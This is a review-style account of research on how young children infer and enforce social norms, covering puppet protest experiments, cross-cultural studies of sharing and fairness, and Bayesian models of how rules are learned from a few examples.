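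The 2016 experiments in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* removed the remaining hints of a convention. An adult took junk out of a rubbish bag and did one thing with it, with no sign that anyone had done it before. Three-year-olds still objected when a puppet used the objects differently. Other children saw the adult do the same thing by accident. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), summarising earlier studies, write that children protest more after an intentional action than after an unintentional one. Children see the objects move the same way in both cases, so seeing the movement cannot by itself explain the difference.

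This readiness to see a norm behind almost any deliberate action is known as promiscuous normativity. In the 2011 results, an improvising adult prompted much less protest than a confident one, but 17 of the 32 children who had watched an improviser still objected at least once. A deliberate action may be enough to suggest a rule, and signs that the action is well known would then strengthen the suggestion, which would explain why the confident adult prompted more protest.

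The tendency to infer a general rule from one action seems to appear at around three. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (2019) that toddlers already correct a person who departs from a simple game the toddlers have learned. But according to Schmidt, children under three less readily infer a rule for everybody from one action, and may need more support or spoken instruction.

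### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy steps that contribute nothing to an action's goal, which psychologists call over-imitation. If an adult polishes a toy jewel and knocks on it before putting it back, many children will knock on it too. Butler and colleagues describe three explanations. Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children automatically see any deliberate action as necessary for the result, even though they can pick out the useless steps when asked. Over and Carpenter think that children know the step is useless and copy it to be like the person they are watching. Kenward and colleagues argued in 2011 that children see the step as part of how one does the activity, even though the result doesn't depend on it, much as blowing out candles is part of a birthday.

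These explanations make different predictions about how children react to what others do. A child who knocks on the jewel to feel close to the adult has no reason to mind whether a puppet knocks. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children protested against a puppet only when it left out the useless step. They protested more when the adult had presented the sequence as a method than as a way to reach a goal. In the method condition, they also said explicitly that leaving the step out was a mistake.

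Lyons and colleagues could explain the protest alone, because a child who thought the knocking was necessary might well tell the puppet that it had forgotten something. It is harder for them to explain why the protest differed between the two framings. Over-imitation was common under both, so if children register every deliberate step as necessary, they should have objected equally in each.

Children do not treat these steps as very serious, though. In a 2012 experiment by Kenward, three- to five-year-olds objected more when a puppet tried to polish jewels with a black marker pen than when it sorted them by the wrong colour or didn't knock on them.

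Preschoolers also consider material costs and copy useless actions selectively (Keupp and others, 2016). If they really believed that a useless action was necessary, they should copy it even when it is expensive. *Is the majority always right?* (Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan, 2023) reviews related experiments in which children departed from what most people did when this earned them a better reward. In another experiment, children copied a majority's useless action much more often when onlookers approved of it and disapproved of a dissenter's more efficient method.

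These findings fit learning a convention better than they fit a mistake about cause and effect. But they fit a wish for approval about equally well, since a child who wants approval would also copy what onlookers praise and stop when copying becomes too demanding. The protests against puppets favour the norm explanation, because the child could have won approval just by performing the step.

### Whom a rule binds

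A learner that readily infers rules needs some way to limit whom they apply to. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) tested whether three-year-olds hold outsiders to the rules of their own group. An adult gave the child a bracelet that matched her own and that of a puppet named Max, and announced that the three of them were "Daxos". A second puppet, Henri, had a French accent and a black bracelet, and introduced himself as a "Fendi" from far away.

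The adult then demonstrated four game-like actions, saying "We do it like this!", and turned away while one of the puppets did something else with the same objects. Children objected in an average of 1.81 of the four tasks when the puppet was Max and 0.56 when it was Henri. Thirteen of the 16 children who saw Max objected at least once, compared with 6 of the 16 who saw Henri.

For another 32 children, the puppet destroyed something the adult had made, for example by popping a balloon on which she had drawn a flower. This time the puppet's group made no difference. The children objected in an average of 1.81 tasks when Max did it and 1.75 when Henri did. They also corrected both puppets equally often on practical tasks, such as getting a music box to play, so they were not simply too shy to correct a foreigner.

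After the balloon-popping and similar acts, the researchers asked the children which puppet should play with a toy dolphin. Only 7 of the 16 children who had seen Max destroy things chose him, compared with most children in the other conditions. Children seem to have favoured Max for belonging to their group even when he played a game wrongly, but not when he committed a moral offence.

Three-year-olds can limit an arbitrary rule to the people who share it, without excusing outsiders who cause harm. But the adult helped them a good deal by saying "we" as she demonstrated and by reminding the children who met Henri that he was not a Daxo. The experiment doesn't show whom children would apply the rule to if the adult had said nothing about groups.

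People can also opt out of a conventional rule by leaving the game, but they cannot opt out of a moral rule such as the one against hurting others. Josephs and Rakoczy (2016) had a puppet tell 48 three-year-olds whether it was taking part in an activity, and then keep or break a conventional or moral rule. The children's reactions reflected this difference, which is further evidence that they do not object to every departure from what they have seen.

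### From what a group does to what its members ought to do

In all of these experiments, a child sees one person act. In everyday life, children more often see what many people do, which is a descriptive regularity, and they seem to readily turn it into a rule. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about invented groups, such as the Hibbles and the Glerks, whose members had different habits. In a typical result described by Heyes, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed".

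Nobody had told the children that the group cared what its members listened to. But the children were answering an adult's questions, and an adult who mentions a group's taste in music may seem to be hinting that it matters. The children may also use "not allowed" more loosely than adults do. According to Heyes, both children and adults disapprove even of animals that behave unusually for their species, which can hardly be breaking a convention.

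Adults also go from "common" to "right" to some extent. In one experiment, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar" from examples that gave its length and how good it was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar reflected both how common each length was and how well it worked. So this is probably a lasting habit of thought and not just a confusion of early childhood.

Hardecker and colleagues tested whether children would also enforce what a group does. They showed 180 four- and five-year-olds videos of other children dropping balls into a box with three coloured tubes. One group saw three children each put a ball into the same tube. A second group also saw a dissenter put three balls into a different tube. A control group saw two children use different tubes, three balls each. The dissenter used three balls so that participants saw both tubes used equally often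 and only the number of people using each tube differed.

Three puppets then each chose a different tube. Participants who had seen a unanimous majority mostly copied it and protested against puppets that did not. Participants who had also seen a dissenter copied and protested less. One exception at the start thus weakened the rule, much as repeated exceptions gradually did in the experiment by Butler and colleagues.

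The experimenter had told all the participants that they could win a surprise if they played the game correctly, so they already knew there was a right way to play and only had to find out what it was. The experiment is good evidence that children use a majority to work out a rule's content, but weaker evidence that a majority alone convinces them that a rule exists.

Children also enforce rules they make up themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy. Some did this with puppets and others did it alone, and some of those who did it alone then also played alone. When a new puppet played differently, children in all groups protested at similar rates, including those who had invented and played the game by themselves. A group of 64 three-year-olds also protested, but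 less often. Describing the activity as a game with rules, instead of a way to play, made no apparent difference.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children protest because they have detected a convention, since a five-year-old who has just invented a way to play knows that no group has agreed to it. Perhaps children think, reasonably, that whoever invents a game may set its rules. It is also possible that they object to any departure from how things were done before, and that their protests are less normative than the word "ought" suggests.

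### Surprise and "pushy words"

Heyes develops that second possibility into a rival explanation of normative protest. People and animals generally like what is familiar and tend to find unexpected events unpleasant. A child who has watched an adult push the block expects to see the same action again. When the puppet tips the board instead, the child finds the mismatch mildly unpleasant and may also feel a loss of approval, because copying adults has earned smiles in the past. The child therefore tries to restore the familiar event.

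Heyes gives an equally simple explanation of the children's normative language. By the age of two or three, many children have learned that "No!", "Stop!" and "must", which she calls "pushy words", tend to change what other people do. A child with no idea that the puppet has broken a rule can still use these words to influence it, just as a baby learns to move a mobile by kicking. Heyes finds it odd to suppose that the children in these experiments are expressing norms, because they have seen one person do something once and have no evidence that it is normal, let alone required. If they are expressing norms, she writes, their normativity is "perverted rather than 'promiscuous'".

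That objection is weaker than it sounds. A learner with a strong bias towards rules will infer some that don't exist, but the bias can still help if most deliberate actions by adults follow a convention and mistaken guesses are easy to correct.

Her own evidence is suggestive at best. In one study, an adult ripped a page out of a library book in front of preschoolers, and researchers recorded the children's brain activity at other times. Children who protested had shown a different early brain response, one that reflects attention, to pictures of people doing harm. On either account, paying closer attention to harm could make a child more likely to protest.

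Existing experiments rule out the simplest version of her explanation, that children protest because an unfamiliar movement surprises them. In the building-block game, Max used the blocks in a very familiar way, and children objected much more often when he had said he was playing the game than when he had said he was not. In the 2011 study, neither the puppet's action nor the adult's changed between conditions, but children protested more than twice as often when the adult acted confidently.

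But children could be surprised for other reasons. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, point out that when Max announces that he will dax and then does something else, his action doesn't match his words. The child may be reacting to this mismatch rather than to a broken rule. The opting-out experiments have the same weakness, at least for conventional rules. A child might also be less surprised when a stranger with a foreign accent plays differently than when Max does, which would explain the difference between Daxos and Fendis.

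The mismatch cannot explain the 2011 results, because there the puppet said only "Now I have that." Heyes can instead appeal to the child's history of rewards. Adults probably smile more when a child copies a confident action than a clumsy or accidental one, so the child comes to expect more reward from copying confident actions. This may be true, but one can imagine a history of rewards to fit almost any result, and nobody in these studies measured what the children had experienced.

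Heyes therefore proposes experiments in which researchers control that experience. In one, they would make the puppet's alternative action as familiar to the child as the adult's. If protest comes from surprise, it should fade. In another, they would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. Surprise should then lead the children to object when the puppet copies the adult instead of when it acts differently. If children are enforcing a rule, she expects neither change to have much effect. No one had run these experiments when she published her paper in 2023.

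The reversal test would be less decisive than she suggests. A child who wins a reward for doing the opposite of the adult has good reason to conclude that the game is played that way, so a rule-learner would also object to a puppet that copied the adult. The familiarity test has a similar problem if the child gets to know the alternative by watching people choose it, because their choices are evidence that it is acceptable. The alternative would have to become familiar without suggesting a rule, for instance through repeated accidents. If children then stopped protesting, there would be a strong case that surprise explains their protests.

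Brandl and colleagues raise two further possible explanations that involve neither surprise nor norms. Children may side with the adult who introduced the game, as they would if somebody disobeyed her. They may also think the puppet wants to play but does not know how, and step in to help. In their view, the 2008, 2011 and 2012 studies rule out neither explanation.

The concern about authority is weakest where the adult was a stranger absorbed in his own work who had told nobody to do anything. The concern about helping is harder to dismiss, because the warm-up presents the puppet as clumsy and observers count teaching it the game as a form of protest. A child who says "it goes like this" may be offering a friendly lesson. But a child giving a lesson still assumes there is a right way to play, so helping would cast more doubt on whether the child disapproves than on whether the child believes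 in a rule.

Brandl and colleagues list one study as free of all these problems, a 2011 experiment by Rossano and colleagues in which a puppet interfered with people's property. It shows that three-year-olds object to more than disobedience or incompetence. But children hear about respecting property every day, so the experiment can't show that they infer an arbitrary rule from one action.

### What a protest cannot show

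A child who stays silent might not have noticed a rule, might not care about it, or might just be shy. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who had corrected Max more often in the warm-up also protested more in the main tasks, with a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age. These experiments therefore partly measure boldness. This hardly affects comparisons between conditions, but it makes the share of children who protest a poor estimate of the share who have inferred a norm.

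Protest also reveals little about what the child thinks the rule requires. Tipping the board breaks both a rule about using suction heads and a broader rule about using tools, so a child could object on either ground. To find out how widely the child generalises, researchers would need puppets that depart from the demonstration in different ways, such as one that pushes the block with a spoon.

Some critics worry that children may treat experiments with puppets as play and enjoy bossing a toy about. Hardecker and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Stengelin and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds protested at similar rates against puppets, other children and adults. That is reassuring, although it doesn't prove that there is no difference.

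The narrow range of children and materials is a bigger limitation. Most of these experiments come from a small circle of researchers who recruited children through daycare centres and preschools in German cities. The board with the gutter appears in the studies of 2008, 2011, 2012 and 2015. The children in the 2011 study were all native German speakers. Their teachers and parents may well reward a child for speaking up when somebody does something wrong. In a community where children are not supposed to correct others, children could make the same inference without showing it in this kind of experiment.

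## Comparisons of children's sharing and rule enforcement across societies

A result from German daycare centres could be true of young children in general or only of those growing up in Germany. To find out which, researchers run the same experiment in societies that differ in language, schooling, livelihood and family life. A custom peculiar to one place can't explain behaviour that children share in all of these societies, but if children differ in the same ways as the adults around them, they have probably learned the behaviour locally. Behaviour found everywhere could still be learned. For example, adults in every society correct children, so children everywhere could learn from this to correct others.

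### Correcting peers in eight societies

Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight for *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022). Some lived in the cities of La Plata in Argentina, Leipzig in Germany and Pune in India. The others came from five rural communities: the Haiǁom of Namibia (hunter-gatherers who settled only recently), the Kikuyu and Samburu of Kenya, the Quechua of Bolivia and the Wichí of Argentina.

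The children learned to sort blocks that were red or blue and round or square. A video taught half of them to sort by colour and the other half by shape, with phrases such as "This is how you play this game." On another day, children first watched a partner who had learned the same rule. The researchers then paired each child with one who, unknown to both, had learned the other rule. One child played while the other watched.

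Children who were watching stepped in about three and a half times as often when the player followed the other rule. They stepped in more often on average in all eight societies, although in Leipzig the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped.

Haiǁom children intervened most and Leipzig children least. The researchers had expected children in large cities to intervene most, and thought Haiǁom children might not intervene at all, since hunter-gatherer groups tend to be egalitarian and to tolerate disobedience in children. To explain the result, they suggest that Haiǁom children often play roughly together with little adult supervision, and that German adults disapprove of confronting norm-breakers more than Indian and Argentinian adults do. They came up with these explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations need testing. Still, the ranking eases the worry that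 protest experiments with puppets make children seem readier to correct others than they are. If Leipzig is typical of Germany, German samples probably lead researchers to underestimate how readily children correct others.

Children in the five rural communities also corrected each other with commands such as "don't do it" clearly more often than by talking about rules, while children in the cities used both about equally. An observer who counted only talk about rules would miss much of the correcting in the rural communities.

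Some of the corrections seem to have worked. Twenty of the 188 players switched to the other child's rule, and in those pairs the watching child had intervened 22 times on average, compared with 9 in the other pairs.

The video explicitly taught the children a rule, so the experiment is evidence about how children enforce rules, not how they infer them. It also doesn't rule out Heyes's suggestion that children protest out of surprise. The matching pairs always came first, so children may have grown bolder by the time they faced a conflict. The youngest participants were five, because younger children at some rural sites had been too shy to take part. We therefore still don't know whether a Samburu three-year-old would infer a rule from a single action.

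### Two games with something to lose

A child gives up almost nothing by telling a peer to sort differently, so researchers use games from economics to test whether children will give something up to uphold a standard.

In the dictator game, one player divides some goods between themselves and another player, who has no say. In the simplest version, a child either keeps two rewards or keeps one and gives the other player one, so sharing leaves the child with one fewer.

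In the inequity game, two children sit facing each other, and an experimenter puts sweets on a tray for each of them. One child decides for both by pulling a handle. The green handle delivers the sweets, and the red handle tips them all into a bowl in the middle, so that neither child gets any. A child who refuses an offer gives up their own sweets to make the outcome equal. Refusing is never generous, because the partner also gets nothing.

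In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues had 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 play this game in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. About half of the deciding children received offers of one sweet for themselves and four for their partner, and the others received the reverse. All also received equal offers, which provided a baseline rate of refusal.

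In all seven societies, children came to refuse offers that gave them less than their partner. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by age ten in Mexico. Children came to refuse offers that gave them more than their partner only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they did so several years later.

Only a child's refusal to get more than a partner is good evidence of concern about being unfair to somebody else. A child who refuses to get less may want to stop a rival from getting ahead. Some refusals to get less aren't social. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013), some children turned down the smaller share with no partner there, although they did so more often with one. Eight- and nine-year-olds turned down the larger share only in front of a partner. They may have cared about the partner, or about what the partner would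 think of them.

Many much older children will accept an unfair advantage for themselves, whatever infants expect when somebody else hands out cookies. But Blake and colleagues tested no adults, so we can't tell from their results whether children in each place were moving towards the local adult standard.

### When sharing begins to match local norms

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) compared sharing across eight societies, ranging from the cities of Berlin and Phoenix to Hadza foragers in Tanzania. The participants, 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults, played a two-option dictator game with an anonymous recipient who was not in the room.

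Before choosing, everyone watched a video of a local adult talking about the two options. In the baseline version, the adult called both OK. After watching it, 54% of American adults shared, compared with only 20% of Hadza adults and 20% of Shuar adults, who live in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Adults in seven of the societies also judged which of two other videos was more correct, one that called sharing right or one that called keeping both rewards right. People were more likely to share if they preferred the pro-sharing video. They were also more likely to share if many others in their society preferred it, which suggests that local standards influence people beyond their personal convictions.

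Children who saw the baseline video began to choose like the adults of their own society at about eight, and did so reliably by nine or ten. In six of the societies, the researchers showed other children one of the two one-sided videos. The video favouring sharing reliably made children share more, starting at about six to eight, or by four in Berlin and Phoenix. The video favouring keeping both rewards had a weaker and less consistent effect.

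According to *How to become good*, an account of the same research for general readers, the youngest children passed tests on what the adult in the videos recommended, but the recommendation made little difference to what they did. Similarly, in a Boston study, children aged three and four said they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave 13%. By seven or eight, children gave what they said they should.

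In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) tested whether children would make a sacrifice to punish selfishness. The 603 participants, aged 4 to 14 and from six societies, could give up one of their three tokens to take a token from a child who had either shared or kept everything. By nine or ten, children in Berlin, La Plata, Phoenix and Pune reliably punished selfish children more than generous ones. Results from the 32 Shuar and 61 Wichí children pointed the same way but were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

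Here too, some children first heard an adult recommend a norm. In La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, older children punished selfishness more when the adult had recommended punishing selfishness than when the adult had recommended punishing generosity. But the recommendation to punish generosity had no reliable effect on how often children punished it. The children had just confirmed in a comprehension test that the adult called punishing generosity good, so they evidently don't adopt every norm an adult states. They may have an inborn bias against such norms, but by the age of eight they have also had years to learn that people don't punish generosity.

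These studies suggest that children enforce rules before they are willing to make sacrifices for them. Between five and eight, children in very different societies correct a peer when doing so requires no sacrifice. They usually don't share as local adults do, or give up something of their own to punish selfishness, until they are eight to ten. Even a child who readily looks for rules has to learn from the local community whether half of its people share or a fifth.

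The reason costly fairness takes so long to develop is less clear. Children may need years to learn the local norm, but ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in four of the six societies where children saw the one-sided videos, telling children under six what was right did not reliably change what they did. They may also need more self-control or a stronger wish to do what others expect. Ten-year-olds have more experience and more self-control than five-year-olds, so comparing age groups can't separate these causes. Studies of children who move between societies would help, because these children have less experience of the local norm than others their age.

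The timetable also has exceptions. In Pune and on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, older children shared less often than adults did. House and colleagues point out that adults in both places were divided about which choice was correct, so children had no clear standard to move toward. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

*Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* describes a larger exception, from the Philippines. The researchers gave five sweets each to 179 children aged 3 to 18, who could keep or share them. Children shared more in camps where adults shared more, and age made little difference. Perhaps children learn local norms sooner when they live in small camps and can see most of what adults give away. Something else about a camp, such as how much food it has, may also affect how much both adults and children share.

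### Learning about a neighbourhood from eleven scenes

Children live in a place for years before their sharing matches that of local adults, but they aren't necessarily slow to learn. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) tested how much children aged nine to eleven learn from a short slideshow. The 99 children, all from the Boston area, saw photographs of eleven everyday scenes in an unfamiliar "Neighborhood X". In one version people behaved well, for instance by putting a cup in the bin or handing back dropped money. In the other, the same people dropped litter or pocketed the money.

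Afterwards, the children estimated how many people in Neighborhood X would do five things, three of which had not appeared in the slideshow. Those who had seen the bad behaviour expected residents to be much less helpful and honest, even in the three new situations. Then the children divided 13 quarters (25-cent coins) between themselves and an anonymous child from the neighborhood. They gave the other child a median of five after the unpleasant slideshow and six after the pleasant one, although neither slideshow had shown anyone dividing money.

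Before the slideshow, the children had also divided 13 quarters with a child from their own neighbourhood, giving a median of six. The unpleasant slideshow therefore lowered giving, but the pleasant one did not raise it. Giving had little room to rise, since 40 of the 99 children had already given more than half to the child from their neighbourhood. Children may also lower their standards more easily than they raise them. The researchers cite experiments in which children became less generous in ungenerous surroundings, but only teenagers and adults readily became more generous in generous ones.

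The effect seemed limited to Neighborhood X. At the end, the children could help the researchers with a dull coding task, and which slideshow they had seen made no clear difference to how much of it they did. This is only weak evidence that the effect was local, because helping a researcher is very different from sharing money with another child.

The children may have learned only how people in Neighborhood X usually behave. They had estimated what residents would do, and their own views on whether each behaviour was acceptable did not change. A child could give less there because everyone else seems to, without thinking that people ought to give less. Schroeder and colleagues also can't rule out that children saw the badly behaved residents as outsiders, or wanted to punish them.

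Children of this age may also have learned from experience that people who litter tend to be inconsiderate in other ways. The sample was mostly white children from well-off homes, and the researchers did not preregister their predictions.

### Schools, strangers and wasted sweets

Distant societies differ in many ways, so it is hard to attribute a difference between their children to norms alone. Schooling is one alternative explanation. The Ugandan children who refused an unfair advantage attended schools that had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Blake and colleagues say this contact may have spread Western ideas about equal shares, and suggest testing children elsewhere in Uganda who have a similar culture but attend different kinds of schools.

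The same game can also mean different things in different societies. In the inequity game, a child who refuses an unfair offer has to let food go to waste. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a 2026 study, led by the psychologist Dorsa Amir, of more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in five societies. Young children in all five tended to favour their own interests, and from about age eight their choices moved towards local values. Among the Shuar, those values were avoiding waste and making the most of what they had. A Shuar child who accepts an unequal offer may therefore be following a local norm, but an experimenter could easily mistake this for indifference to fairness.

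The people present can also affect children's choices. In earlier dictator games, House and his collaborators found that young children shared more than children in middle childhood. They did not find this in the 2019 study, perhaps because the recipient no longer sat opposite the child. The effect of the experimenter's presence is harder to assess. Some children may share to please an adult, and the fieldworkers in the 2019 study knew its hypotheses. In the 2013 experiments on the inequity game, children refused unequal offers just as often whether or not the experimenter had made them on purpose, so they were probably not bargaining with her. They might still have chosen differently with no adult watching.

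*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by comparing neighbours. BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo and regularly share with each other, but they have different sharing norms. The study was a registered report, meaning that the researchers published their plan and predictions in advance. They predicted that children would learn to share like adults within their own group before learning to do so with the other group.

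The results did not support this. The probability that sharing within the group came first was 43% for the Bandongo and 57% for the BaYaka, below the 75% threshold the researchers had set for support. They conclude that children learn both kinds of norm by middle childhood, but the data from the game are too uncertain to show that. Their model estimated that children's sharing became adult-like between ages 11.5 and 13.3, with ranges from about 5 or 6 to between 18 and 20. It also estimated that children start out sharing 42% of the time and that adults share 36% to 45% of the time, so there is almost no change whose timing could be estimated.

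The groups differed more clearly in interviews. When adults described how they had learned to share within their own group, 63% of the Bandongo mentioned instruction, compared with 13% of the BaYaka. Most BaYaka said they had watched and imitated others. These memories are incomplete. The researchers often saw adults send BaYaka children round with plates of food in the evening, but no BaYaka adult mentioned learning that way.

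The game itself may be the biggest problem. BaYaka norms allow anyone to ask for a share of what somebody has, and the owner must give it. Yet BaYaka adults in the game shared their sweets only about 40% of the time. The recipient was an anonymous person, represented by a coloured figurine, who could not ask for anything. Lew-Levy and colleagues warn that choices in such games are unlikely to reflect how people there share with those they know.

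## Computer models of how children infer rules from few cases

A child who corrects a puppet has inferred a rule from a few observations. Experiments show which rules children infer, but they reveal little about how children infer them. To study this process, researchers give a computer program, usually a Bayesian one, a set of starting assumptions and evidence like the child's, then compare its conclusions with the child's. If the program matches people only when it has a certain bias, that is some evidence that people have the same bias, or something with the same effect.

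### Bayes' rule and the size principle

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible rules and a prior for each one, which is its probability before any evidence. The learner also needs a likelihood for each rule, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that rule were the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(rule | evidence) = P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(evidence)

The result is the posterior, the rule's probability given the evidence. Dividing by P(evidence) makes the posteriors of all the rules add up to one.

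Suppose a child arrives on an island where two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, are equally common. Somebody points out four islanders wearing ribbons and says each is breaking the rule. All four are Glerks. The rule could forbid ribbons only for Glerks, or for everyone. Both fit what the child has seen, since nobody has said that Hibbles are allowed to wear ribbons.

If the rule binds only Glerks, every violator must be a Glerk, so the likelihood of four Glerks is 1. If it binds everyone and the four are a random sample of violators, each has a one in two chance of being a Glerk, so the likelihood is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the rule binds only Glerks is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/16) = 16/17, or about 0.94.

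Under the size principle, when examples come at random from the cases a rule covers, the narrowest rule that fits them gains support with each further example. Here the narrow rule covers half as many people as the general one, so each new Glerk doubles the odds in its favour.

The principle also applies outside norms. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates it with a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than five. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as a ten-sided one.

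Priors can offset the size principle. If a child initially thinks the general rule, which binds everyone, is nine times as likely as the narrow one, the narrow rule starts with a probability of 0.1 and reaches only 0.64 (16/25) after four Glerks. After three, the general rule is still slightly ahead. This child would need to see seven Glerks to be about as confident in the narrow rule as the child with equal priors was after four.

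The calculation also depends on how the four examples were chosen. If the person pointing had spent the day in a Glerk village, all four violators would have been Glerks under either rule, so the likelihoods would be equal and the child would have learned nothing about who the rule applies to.

### Whom people think a rule binds

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight on a version of this example. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, where roughly a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the words "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether other islanders were also breaking the rule, and repeated the task with hats.

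The researchers varied the share of the population that belonged to the group in the video. If the rule applied to everyone, four random violators would rarely all come from a small minority, but they could easily all come from a large majority. People who follow the size principle should therefore infer a narrow rule more often when the violators belong to a minority. The table shows how often participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group, next to the predictions for a Bayesian learner with equal priors.

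| Share of islanders in the violators' group | Unbiased Bayesian learner | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' judgments moved in the direction the size principle predicts, but both adults and children applied the rule to outsiders much more often than the unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues call this an inclusive bias.

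The bias was strongest in the youngest children. When the violators came from a 20% minority, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for seven- and eight-year-olds. Only the older children's judgments showed that they took the group's size into account. But when asked to state the rule, even the younger children who gave a clear answer tended to state a narrow one more often when the violators were a minority. The task may have been hard for some of them, since in 22% of trials children did not apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the violators' own group.

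Some psychologists have proposed that just noticing two groups leads children to assume that each has its own rules. This tendency can't explain the adults' results, because both groups were present and liked ribbons equally, regardless of which was the minority. The young children's answers suggest the opposite tendency. But these participants heard about particular violations, while the children in Steven Roberts's experiments heard general statements about what a group does, which may suggest a group rule more strongly.

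A learner who follows the size principle needs some bias of this kind. With equal priors, the learner always prefers the narrow rule when all the violators come from one group, however large that group is. If the learner also considers still narrower rules, such as one that applies only to the four islanders in the video, the learner chooses the narrowest and never generalises.

It is less clear why the younger children paid so little attention to group size. They probably don't lack the statistical ability. In a 2010 experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds saw somebody pick blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles and concluded that the person liked blue flowers. Five-year-olds may expect general rules so strongly that four examples can't change their minds. Or they may not treat violations that an adult points out as a random sample.

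### Why people favour rules about acts

The size principle can also apply to what a rule forbids. In *Rational rules*, Nichols calls a rule act-based if it prohibits producing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. "Do not drop litter" is act-based. "See that there is no litter" is wider, because somebody who walks past a crisp packet also breaks the rule. Everybody who drops litter breaks both rules, so a child who only hears complaints about dropping it has reason to favour the narrower one.

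Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, tested whether people learn rules in this way. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the experiments, participants who saw only examples of somebody breaking a rule by causing an outcome counted similar acts as violations, but not failures to prevent that outcome. Participants counted such failures as violations only if the examples had included some.

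A single example was enough to produce this pattern, which is surprising if the size principle alone explains it. If half of all violations of the wider rule were acts, one example would raise the probability of the act-based rule only from 0.5 to 0.67. If nine people walked past for every one who dropped something, one example would raise it to 0.91. The size principle does not determine which way of counting is right. A learner might also expect rules to be act-based before seeing any example.

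A different objection in the commentary is that this way of learning makes sense for arbitrary rules but not for moral ones. People can ask what a moral rule is for and extend it to cases that would otherwise defeat its purpose, much as lawmakers close a loophole. Someone who thinks the litter rule exists to keep the park clean has a reason to pick up the crisp packet, and no number of examples about dropping litter would provide that reason.

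May adds that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as not repaying a debt or forgetting a birthday, and that a theory of moral learning must also explain how people learn the rules against them. The size principle allows for such learning if children hear complaints about omissions, as they surely do when they forget to say thank you.

May also doubts that children learn the finer points of rules, such as when a white lie is acceptable, from instruction alone. They probably also notice what happens when people tell one. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) shows that people adjust their use of moral rules in light of the results. Its 2,328 participants faced a series of 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice they saw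 the consequences, and they gradually moved towards whichever approach had worked better. The models of Nichols and Partington leave out this kind of evidence because they learn only from labelled violations.

### What a teacher leaves out

People also draw conclusions about cases that nobody has mentioned. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm where an older mouse teaches the younger ones the rules. Some adults read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, while others read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).

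Adults who had read about permissions gave an average rating of 1.93, and those who had read about prohibitions gave 5.74. Both ratings make sense if the teacher chooses which rules to mention in order to be informative. An older mouse who wanted the young ones to know that every barn is open, or that every barn is closed, would hardly mention only two.

After hearing two prohibitions, older children in a sample of 103 four- to six-year-olds were more likely than younger ones to think the green barn was allowed. Children may therefore still be learning to draw this conclusion at an age when they already readily enforce rules. The sample was smaller than the planned 120, so the age difference needs confirming.

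### Learning the prior from earlier rules

In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the learner infers from earlier cases both particular rules and what rules tend to be like. This general belief becomes its prior for the next rule. Researchers call such a belief an overhypothesis, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

A child on the island could arrive at the nine-to-one prior for general rules after learning only eight rules. Suppose the child starts with no idea what share of rules bind everyone, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the first eight rules the child learns all bind everyone, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the ninth does too is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.9. With this prior, the child would be slow to infer a narrow rule from four Glerks.

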